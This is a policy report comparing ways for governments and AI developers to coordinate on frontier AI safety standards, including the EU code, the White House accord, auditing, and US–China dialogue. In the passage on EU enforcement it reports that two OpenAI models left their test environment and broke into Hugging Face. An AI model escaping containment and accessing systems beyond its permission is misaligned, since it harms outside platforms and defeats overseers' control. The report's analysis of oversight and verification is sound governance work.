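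The EU has a large market and an AI law. The Netherlands and Japan could in principle withhold chip-making equipment from a country that is careless about AI safety, but they would lose sales and might provoke the United States. Their control of this equipment is therefore better suited to a joint policy with the United States than to pressuring it.

Testing expertise is easier to use. The testing network's third joint exercise showed that its other members can work together without the United States. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments without their own testers. But a club that relied on one institute would repeat the weakness the 737 MAX exposed in aviation.

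Funding can expand that capacity. Britain's latest budget set aside £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier models, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services. A sum of this size goes further in testing than in training, because testers don't have to build the models they examine. Even generous funding would not soon reduce American and Chinese dominance of computing power.

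The same countries depend on the companies they hope to regulate. American export controls briefly cut off two of Anthropic's models in June, which Manthorpe says caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. Chatham House considers attempts at self-sufficiency hopeless and recommends building sovereignty through coalitions. It argues that dozens of countries need similar technology for their public services. That gives them a practical reason to work together even if they disagree about the risks of future models.

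### The case for middle powers acting together

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that a country needs minimum standards for the AI models, mostly American and Chinese, that it plans to build its economy and public services on. The more the country uses these models, the more damage a hidden fault would do. Ritchie compares going without such standards to the light regulation of banks before 2008, which looked good for growth until the risks became clear.

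One country may be too small to insist on such standards, but several could combine their markets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that passing a safety test costs an American developer 10 a year, and that its yearly profits are 8 in the EU, 3 in Japan, 2 in Britain and 1 in South Korea.

| What the four markets require | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
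| A different test in each | 8, 3, 2 and 1 | 10 in each | Leave all four |
| One shared test | 14 | 10 | Comply |
| One shared test, with an American penalty of 6 for cooperating | 14 | 16 | Leave |

Combining the markets helps only because the developer can take one test for all of them. If each government added its own requirements, each new member would raise the cost and reduce the advantage. Real tests overlap more than the example assumes, and the EU's market alone has often been enough to change companies' behaviour. But the calculation shows why harmonisation can give middle powers bargaining strength as well as saving money.

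A shared test would also reduce the harm from fragmentation. Developers could plan for one set of requirements, and a government without its own testers could rely on a partner's results. The club would already have working procedures if a later American administration wanted to join, much as the medicines club did when China joined.

### The case that it would bind nobody who matters

Critics can point to the last row of the table. Washington doesn't need a formal penalty if companies comply with a request, as the dispute over British testing suggests. Companies would have to obey a direct order, however large the other markets were. The club could ban the model in response, but its hospitals, banks and cyber defenders would then lose a tool that their rivals could still use.

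That makes the threat less credible than Nordhaus's carbon tariff, which brings money to the countries that impose it. Banning a leading model harms the countries that ban it for as long as the ban lasts. European governments asked for more access to American models after the June cutoff, so a developer might reasonably expect them to back down first. A club could make a smaller threat, such as excluding an untested model only from public contracts, but the developer would also lose less by ignoring it.

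Membership might require little, as in the Powering Past Coal Alliance. A state with no frontier developer gives up little by promising to restrain frontier development. Middle powers have some developers, such as the French company Mistral AI, but a rule that applied only to these companies could burden them without restraining the larger American and Chinese competitors that pose most of the risk.

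The most serious gap arises before a product reaches the market. Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself with little human involvement. A company could use such a system inside its laboratory without offering it to any customer in Europe or Japan. European and Japanese governments could refuse to let the company sell later models, but they would have no inspector in the laboratory and might not learn of the danger in time.

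These objections are strong against the claim that middle powers could control frontier development, but much weaker against a club with a narrower purpose. A government that tests the models its hospitals use gives patients some protection whether or not US developers change their plans.

### A minimum club without Washington

The members could begin with rules that need no foreign government's permission.

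| Subject | Could members standardise it without the United States? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for testing released models | Yes, and they could accept one another's results | Developers can restrict access to closed models |
| Tests of open-weight models | Yes, because anyone can download them | A bad result can't recall copies |
| Conditions for public contracts | Yes, through each member's purchasing rules | Members must be willing to refuse a popular model |
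| Incident reports | Yes, for models that companies offer in members' markets | Failures inside a foreign laboratory may stay secret |
| Tests before release | Partly, with a developer's consent | Washington can discourage or forbid access |
| Limits on training and internal use | Only for developers within members' territory | Most frontier computing lies elsewhere |

Public contracts are probably the best place to start. Governments already set conditions for what they buy, so many could act without a new AI law. They could agree that a model for use in health care or benefits must pass the same tests, and that one member's accredited laboratory could run them for all. This would meet three of the four tests of a working standard if the members specified the passing result and refused models that failed. The agreement's influence on outsiders would depend on how much developers wanted the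 contracts.

Members could also prepare for an emergency. Chatham House (2026) recommends expert networks and diplomatic back-channels for AI crises, similar to the Cold War's "red phones", and better information-sharing between governments and companies. Officials could agree in advance whom to call, what evidence to preserve and how to confirm that an AI system caused an incident. They would still depend on the developers for much of that evidence.

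## What part could the leading AI developers play?

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, government leaders discussed AI over lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies, according to Brookings. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and help countries cooperate, Newsday (2026) reported. The two ideas overlap, but Hassabis's body could begin as a club of like-minded states, while Altman's standards would need worldwide acceptance.

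Some press accounts blurred this difference. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributed the call for American leadership to Altman as well, although its quotations from his speech don't mention the United States. Anonymous sources told CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted a US-led coalition, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed the United States could lead one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

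A US-led body would probably base its rules on what American developers already do, so those developers could comply cheaply and would have an advantage in foreign markets. Companies such as France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere, whose chief executives were also at the lunch, therefore have a commercial reason to want a say in the rules. Governments had a more immediate worry, because Washington had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models five days earlier. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called that decision "strictly nationalist".

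### The European code of practice

Developers have already accepted three sets of commitments from or alongside governments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, has the strongest legal backing. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI among the first signatories. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic has also signed, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and as of January 2026 the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

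The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. EU law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. In outline, a signatory promises to:

1. Write a framework for handling severe risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.
2. Define measurable levels of risk in advance, and test the model against them.
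3. Bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company can't find any.
4. Continue with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable.
5. Send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on sale.
6. Report serious incidents, within two days if the model has severely disrupted critical infrastructure and within longer periods for other harms.

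This is much more specific than the Hiroshima code, but under the fourth step each company defines its own acceptable level of risk, so two signatories could get the same test result and make opposite decisions about release.

The AI Office checks compliance. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which gives them more predictable enforcement and less paperwork. This is a small benefit that only signatories get. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in another way.

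Developers can't be fined just for leaving or breaking the code, only for breaking the law. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office quickly began using its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It also depends on companies to disclose their failures. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando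 Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business site Yicai (2026).

### The White House accord

The American equivalent relies on companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results.

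The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives these deadlines and names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
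| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

Some of these promises are easy to check. On 1 January, anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and, if so, which one. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each of the six companies could interpret "minimum internal standards" differently.

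Trump called the White House's accord with major AI developers "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." After companies agreed to deadlines in their safety pledges to the UK, it was still unknown whether missing one would have any consequence (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

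Supporters see the accord as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also called it "a start". The text allows for governments later turning the measures into law. Critics were already arguing before the accord existed that voluntary measures fall short. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre welcomed the June order on testing but warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

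### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI developers to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, arranged further confidential talks. On 4 December the foundation published ten principles, calling on developers to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep people in control, act prudently at the frontier, and share the benefits and burdens fairly.

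Nobody checks whether companies follow these principles, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Their main use may be to embarrass companies. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that others could later quote the principles back at companies that put their names to them. It is unclear which companies did, because LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists several as signatories, while Ditchley Foundation describes people from those companies only as contributors. A company could later claim that it took part in the talks without promising anything.

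| | EU code of practice | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The AI Office, with some outside evaluation | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a board committee | Nobody |
| What follows a breach | Fines or market restrictions if the company has broken the AI Act | No announced penalty | Public criticism |

Meta signed the White House accord but refused the EU code. One company's choices can't establish a pattern, but they fit the warning from Downs and colleagues that good compliance records can come from undemanding promises. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, by contrast, have accepted both the accord and the EU code's safety chapter, so they have promised some form of outside assessment in both the US and the EU.

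### Companies as co-authors

A club of states could have companies help write a code that governments then adopt and enforce. In medicines regulation, companies help draft guidelines that only regulators can approve. Similarly, independent experts wrote the EU code after consulting developers and others, and the Commission and a board of EU member states then judged it adequate. Signatories now meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply it, according to the European Commission.

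If AI companies helped write the standards, governments would need officials who can tell a sound technical objection from a self-serving one. Suppose a company argues that a proposed test is unreliable and should be optional. An official who can't run the test has to trust either the company or its critics. Government testing institutes could rerun it, which would make them useful for writing standards as well as evaluating models. The club should also publish who proposed each change, so outsiders can see where companies weakened the text.

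Developers want a single set of rules, which gives governments something to bargain with. At Évian, Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". A club could offer them one set of requirements for all its members' markets, on condition that those requirements are enforceable.

The four companies that have accepted both texts are a practical place to start. The EU and the United States could agree that one outside evaluation satisfies both, provided the evaluator meets the EU's requirements on skill and independence. The United States would not have to create a new body or adopt European law, and companies would avoid paying for the same work twice. But this would give European rules some influence over American developers, and the administration might resist it for that reason alone.

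### A club of companies

Developers could instead run their own club and inspect one another. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. The accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices.

AI companies already cooperate on technical standards. Brookings gives the example of the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to connect to outside tools. A company gains from using such a protocol only if its product connects to other people's, so it has little reason to cheat. It has more reason to break a safety rule, because it can save money by ignoring the rule while its competitors comply.

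American nuclear operators have reviewed one another's plants since 1979. In an AI version, a team of engineers from other developers might examine a company's safeguards, test records and incident reports, then share a private ranking of the results with all the chief executives. The club would have to keep reviewers away from training methods and other trade secrets. It would also need legal advice, since competitors that agree when to release products risk breaking competition law.

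A regulator backed the nuclear operators' club, and an accident at one plant cost every operator money. AI companies don't share liability in this way. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face, but if it loses, its rivals won't have to pay and might even gain customers.

Sharing the cost of accidents gives developers a financial reason to review each other's safety. Suppose six developers agree to split the cost of any serious accident equally. If an accident costs 60 (an invented number, like the others here), each would pay 10. If a careless member has a 10 percent chance of an accident in a given year, each of the others expects to pay 1 for it. A review that halves the risk saves each of them 0.5, so it is worth doing if it costs each of them less than that.

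However, sharing the cost also cuts the careless member's own expected bill from 6 to 1, which gives it less reason to be careful. A pool without peer review could therefore make accidents more likely. The club would have to charge members more if they ignored reviewers' findings. Companies are unlikely to set up such a pool unless a government requires it.

### Do the rules favour the companies that write them?

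Large developers can afford compliance costs that could ruin a small one. An annual assessment costing $5 million would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $5 billion, but 10 percent at one with sales of $50 million. The largest companies might therefore support an expensive standard partly because it keeps competitors out. They could also use their influence to keep the standard weak. Both are forms of capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage.

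Limiting the strictest requirements to frontier models deals with much of the first problem. Small companies that build applications on someone else's model would not need the same tests, and any company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it evaluated. A new frontier developer would still face a cost that today's leaders avoided when they were small. Governments could reduce that cost by paying for some of the tests or letting developers reuse results from similar models.

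As a remedy for weak rules, Brookings argues that the G7 should accept the executives' offer of common standards, but with real enforcement and the participation of governments and civil society. Otherwise, companies would get uniform rules while governments only appeared to act. The proposal would bind Google and Meta, which both give Brookings general funding. Brookings says this funding does not influence its work.

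Civil society groups could object when a weak rule suits both companies and governments. They would need money, technical staff and access to test results to do more than attend meetings. Enforcement would give companies more reason to follow a rule, but it can also make them lobby harder over the wording, as banks did over the Basel capital rules.

A drawback of the Brookings proposal is that its standards would also cover competition, including whether application developers can connect to the leading models and get enough computing power. These are reasonable subjects for regulation, but American and European governments already disagree about how to regulate large technology companies. A club that tried to settle competition policy at the same time might never finish its safety standard.

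### Would rivals report one another?

AI companies may keep quiet about a competitor's failures because they expect the same treatment in return. At the White House in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one". This is encouraging if they are sharing information about dangers, but less so for an outsider who needs one of them to criticise another.

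The opposite problem is just as plausible, because a company that fears restrictions on its product will show visiting reviewers as little as possible. In June, a warning from another American company reportedly led the government to restrict Anthropic's models. Whatever the motives behind the warning, developers now know that reporting a flaw can take a product off the market for weeks.

The club could reduce both risks by using permanent staff or independent evaluators for most reviews, with engineers from other companies as advisers. It could also give the reviewed company a short period to correct a fault before the findings went to a regulator, though reviewers would have to report an immediate danger at once. Companies would be less candid than nuclear operators are in their secret reviews, but a government would eventually learn about faults that a company refused to correct.

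### Who audits the auditors?

Outside auditors avoid some of the problems of peer review, but companies choose and pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could assess controls it helped design. It could also agree to examine only a few minor risks and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole model.

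Competition between auditors could make this worse. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that careful firms need protection from competitors that undercut them by not doing the work properly. Both the auditor and Desai, who runs an assessment firm, would benefit from rules that require accredited professionals. Their argument is still sound, since classification societies in shipping have the same weakness.

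Desai recommends minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties, published methods and independent checks on the quality of audits. A club could go further by assigning an auditor to each developer and funding the audits through a fee on all developers, so that no developer could reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

The club could also publish auditors' records, as the Paris MoU does for classification societies. But European port inspectors examine thousands of ships a year, while only a few companies release frontier models, so it could take years to see enough serious incidents to tell a bad auditor from an unlucky one. The club would find poor work sooner by having a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests.

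An auditor can report only what the developer lets it see and publish. This is a problem in practice, as Anthropic's redactions of an outside evaluator's evidence show. The accord sends auditors' findings to a committee of the company's own board. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for a standalone AI regulator in an open letter to Congress that LaCasse describes. Such a regulator could also receive the findings and act if the board did not.

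### Developers outside the club

A voluntary code would leave the most reckless companies free to ignore it, but law can extend its requirements to some companies that haven't signed. According to Yicai, EU rules cover foreign providers that supply the European market, so Alibaba and DeepSeek have to comply for models they offer there, even though they haven't signed the code. The rules don't cover developers with no European business.

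Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also put pressure on AI developers, because many businesses rent computing power from them. If all three refused to host a frontier model that had not passed a shared test, its developer would lose many potential customers. But these companies also sell or finance competing models, so they could use safety as an excuse to exclude a rival. A government would therefore have to define the test and hear appeals.

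Hosting rules would only partly restrict open-weight models, because anyone could still run a model that didn't pass on private hardware. European law applies its safety obligations to the most advanced models even when their weights are open.

The White House accord fits these models especially badly. It calls for companies to monitor capabilities and behaviour during deployment, which a developer can't do once other people run the model on their own machines. Outside evaluators would have to finish their work before the developer published the model, and neither the accord nor its December deadlines require this.

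## Must China be inside the club?

The most capable AI developers outside a club of democracies would be Chinese companies, many of which publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Including them would require the cooperation of the Chinese government, which Washington treats as its main technological rival. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that democracies should start without China.

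### A coalition that grows

Under Amodei's plan, democracies would share advanced chips and chip-making machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules and defend one another with AI, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. Over time, the coalition would try to make membership more attractive and exclusion a greater disadvantage. It would admit less closely aligned countries once they were ready to meet its standards, and ideally it would eventually cover the world.

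The safety rules would be compatible versions of those Amodei proposes for the United States. Independent testers would examine every model above a set amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei's second reason for excluding rivals is that he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. On this view, giving a rival chips in return for safer models could be a bad bargain even if the rival kept its word.

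Earlier clubs offer some support for starting with a small group. Medicines regulators from three regions wrote strict guidelines long before China joined and accepted them. A coalition of democracies could likewise begin with regulators that already trust one another.

How much safety a club without China would bring depends partly on how far behind China is. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, a benchmark based on users' preferences. Those preferences are a poor measure of dangerous abilities, but Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said in January that the leading Chinese models were only months behind. If so, an ability the club restricted could appear in a free Chinese model within a year. Members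 could use the delay to repair their software, but they could not stop the release.

The entry terms could also exclude China even if it adopted every safety rule, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties as well as test their models. Amodei has good reasons to care about repression, but a coalition on these terms would offer China nothing for improving safety alone.

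### The case for including outsiders

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's support for binding rules at home but thinks his international plan is too narrow. A biological weapon designed with a model's help would threaten people whether or not their government had joined the coalition. Ryan argues that managing such risks requires verification, which means inspectors need to see the places where the dangers arise, and these may be in countries the members don't trust. It also requires legitimacy, because governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

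A partial club can still help when dangers cross borders. In the earlier example of ten states, nine careful ones cut the yearly chance of a disaster from about 65 percent to about 18 percent. But the members could do little about the remaining outsider, and Ryan's point about verification matters most there.

Ryan's model is the nuclear age, when governments built the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections for rivals as well as friends. But the treaty makes inspections compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons, not for the five recognised nuclear powers. The precedent is therefore less encouraging for AI, because a treaty on the same lines would exempt the United States and China from inspections.

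Ryan also raises a counter-argument that Amodei doesn't make, which is that verification is difficult. Governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan responds that this difficulty is a reason to start early, and proposes beginning with a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI. The most exposed countries would have a central role in setting standards for tests and reports. Many of them have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, yet Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of AI's benefits.

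Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a Chinese critique, is more concerned with motives. It argues that Amodei's proposals suit his own company, because Anthropic already does much of the testing he wants to make compulsory, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face new costs. It also treats his emphasis on democratic values as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. It points out that he would ban fully autonomous weapons at home but not abroad.

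Anthropic does have an interest in the rules, but profit can't be its whole motive, since the article itself concedes that tying the company to American strategy conflicts with its need for customers worldwide. A self-interested proposal can also be a good one. The critique still shows how the coalition looks from China, where officials could easily mistake a sound safety test for a way to protect American companies.

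### Chips as a reward or a barrier

A club can't easily offer chips to a country for following its safety rule while also withholding them to keep that country behind. In the earlier joining inequality, a state loses 10 by following the rule and gains 2 directly. If the club will refuse China chips whatever China does, China has no reason to accept the net loss of 8. If the club offers chips worth more than 8, China gains by joining, but it also gets the computing power that Amodei wants to deny it.

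The reward is probably losing value as well. According to Fudan University, Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. The university also cites a Brookings report that found export controls could limit China's computing power for now but speed up its efforts to build its own supply chain. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. The terms included a payment to the US government and testing in the United States, which raised Chinese fears of tampering.

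US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that there had been few orders by November. He linked this to China's efforts to make its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, denying Chinese developers chips could slow them for a long time, but it also gives them a reason to stop depending on anything a club could later offer.

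Withholding technology from China has not prevented talks. When the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents in September, it kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). In November it tightened those controls only days before the two presidents met. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. So far the two governments have agreed only on measures that require little of either, and a demanding safety rule would strain relations much more.

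The nuclear suppliers' club suggests another approach, since two rival superpowers used it to deny technology to other countries. In May, Bessent similarly described an AI protocol as a way to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. The US and Chinese governments share that aim, but criminals can download open-weight models, so an effective agreement would have to stop companies from publishing the most dangerous ones. Much of that burden would fall on Chinese developers, because open models are central to their business.

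### China's own organisation

China has also proposed a body that any sovereign state could join, without Amodei's test of shared values. Premier Li Qiang announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. It had 29 signatories in July 2026. Its stated aims are to widen access to AI, help poorer countries build their own capacity and narrow the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

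The June 2026 paper *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, most of whose authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compares WAICO with 14 other AI bodies and texts. Besides the 0-to-1 score for breadth, it scores formality out of 5. A body earns a point for publishing a charter, and further points for having permanent staff, its own budget, a procedure for votes and clarity about who belongs. A third score measures what each body emphasises:

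orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each theme receives 0, 0.5 or 1. A positive total means a body leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative total means it leans towards rights and safety.

| Body or text | Breadth | Formality | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | 1 | +2.0 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 3 | 0.0 |
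| Council of Europe convention | 0.40 | 4 | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | 5 | −2.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 0.30 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 0.25 | 3 | −1.0 |

The paper concludes that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine open membership with a focus on development. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in the sample makes development central, so WAICO is addressing a gap. But it tied with two declarations for the lowest score on mechanisms for acting on its aims.

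These scores describe designs more than results. WAICO gets full marks for breadth because any state may join, but its 29 signatories are equal to only about 15 percent of the UN's membership. The paper scored WAICO from a founding statement and several other cases from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be narrower and more precise. It did not test whether independent coders would reach the same scores, and its 15 cases come from a field of more than a hundred. WAICO's formality score also predates the July signatures.

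For a safety club, the orientation score has a more serious flaw. A body that fully emphasised all five themes would score 3 − 2 = +1, the same as one that emphasised sovereignty and ignored everything else, including safety. WAICO's score of +2.0 is therefore weak evidence of whether it would take safety seriously. China's action plan, published alongside the announcement, lists "safety and controllability" among its principles, but a principle does not give a pass-or-fail test for models.

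According to the paper, WAICO will most likely become a forum where developing countries agree on common positions and take them to larger bodies. The paper predicts that members will come mainly from countries absent from Western-led groups, that WAICO will set no political condition for entry, and that few members will also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by rich democracies. If these predictions hold, WAICO could give poorer countries some of the influence that Ryan wants for them. It could also leave two groups of states with few shared members to connect them.

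### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office. According to Fudan University, he and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. However, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned technology issues.

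Progress was faster in the autumn. On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who thought new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

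China's commerce ministry describes the first session, held that month, as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This gives officials a regular occasion to meet, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt work on safety.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the part of their dialogue closest to a shared safety standard. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

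When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. His account leaves the scope unclear, because in the same interview he said the promise covered any military decision made by AI, and then said it covered major operations. A drone strike on a single vehicle might fall under the first version but not the second. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a decision properly or just approved it.

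Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen gathering, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral arrangement remains possible, since Trump has accepted an alert channel with China despite rejecting global rules. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

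### Standards that give little away

Rival states can more easily agree to a rule if following it reveals little about how their developers build models. Incident reporting is a reasonably good example, because a government could report what happened, which systems it affected and whether the danger continued without describing how anyone trained the model. The two sides would still have to agree on which incidents to report and how quickly.

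Details of an attack are more sensitive, because they could teach the other country's hackers how to repeat it. Governments could first warn of the danger and suggest precautions, then share the technical details once the affected companies had repaired their software.

Each side also has a reason to keep its promise. Suppose a government loses 1 unit of value a year by sending honest warnings and gains 3 units by receiving the other's. If it stops sending them and the other side stops in response, it avoids the loss of 1 but gives up the gain of 3. This incentive works only if each government can tell when the other has stopped sending warnings. Some incidents become public later, and officials could then check whether the other government had reported them. An accident that never leaves a laboratory might stay hidden, and neither government is likely to report an attack by its own intelligence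 service.

The two governments could also agree on methods for evaluating models, including how many times to put each question to a model, which tools to allow and how to mark the answers. Each would write its own secret questions, so neither would have to reveal what it knows about biological weapons or hacking. To check that their methods matched, both could test the same open-weight model on a harmless subject and compare scores. American, British and Singaporean testers found large differences this way in 2024, even though their governments were on friendly terms.

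Even harmless exchanges can reveal something. Former US officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They see this as a reason to take part, but Chinese officials could see it as a reason to stay out. Even with shared methods, each side would have to trust what the other said about its secret models. American testers can download and check many Chinese models, but China has no equivalent access to closed American ones.

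Verification tools could narrow that gap by confirming a claim without exposing the model. One established technique is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. It could work as follows:

1. A tester whom both governments accept examines a model and records its fingerprint.
2. The developer installs the model in a data centre.
3. An inspector has the fingerprint calculated again on the installed file.
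4. If the two codes match, the developer is using the model that passed the test.

The inspector never has to read the file, but does have to trust the equipment that calculates the code. The inspector also can't tell from a match whether there are other models in the building or in an undeclared data centre. Large training runs are harder to hide than small ones because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, but small runs produce more capable models as training methods improve.

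Arms control is a partial precedent for agreements between rivals. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites. But a missile is large and hiding one left a cheat with only that one, while a developer who hid an AI model could copy it any number of times. The United States and China could still develop and test verification tools together before agreeing on any limits, which would be a practical way to follow Ryan's advice to start early.

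### Three possible designs

The computing shares below come from the United Nations panel's figures for large known clusters.

| Design | Computing power covered | What would hold it together | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies first | At most 85% | Shared chips, markets and trust between regulators | Chinese developers stay outside |
| US–China core | 90% | Each side's fear of accidents and misuse in the other | Little trust, and other countries get no vote |
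| Two clubs with a common baseline | Up to 100%, but only for the baseline | Separate benefits within each club, plus shared warnings | The baseline may demand too little |

Democracies could write the most demanding rule, because their regulators have the best chance of relying on one another's tests. Reaching the 85 percent would require every country except China to join, including many that are not democracies. Without the United States, the figure would be 10 percent at most, so this design depends even more on the United States than on China.

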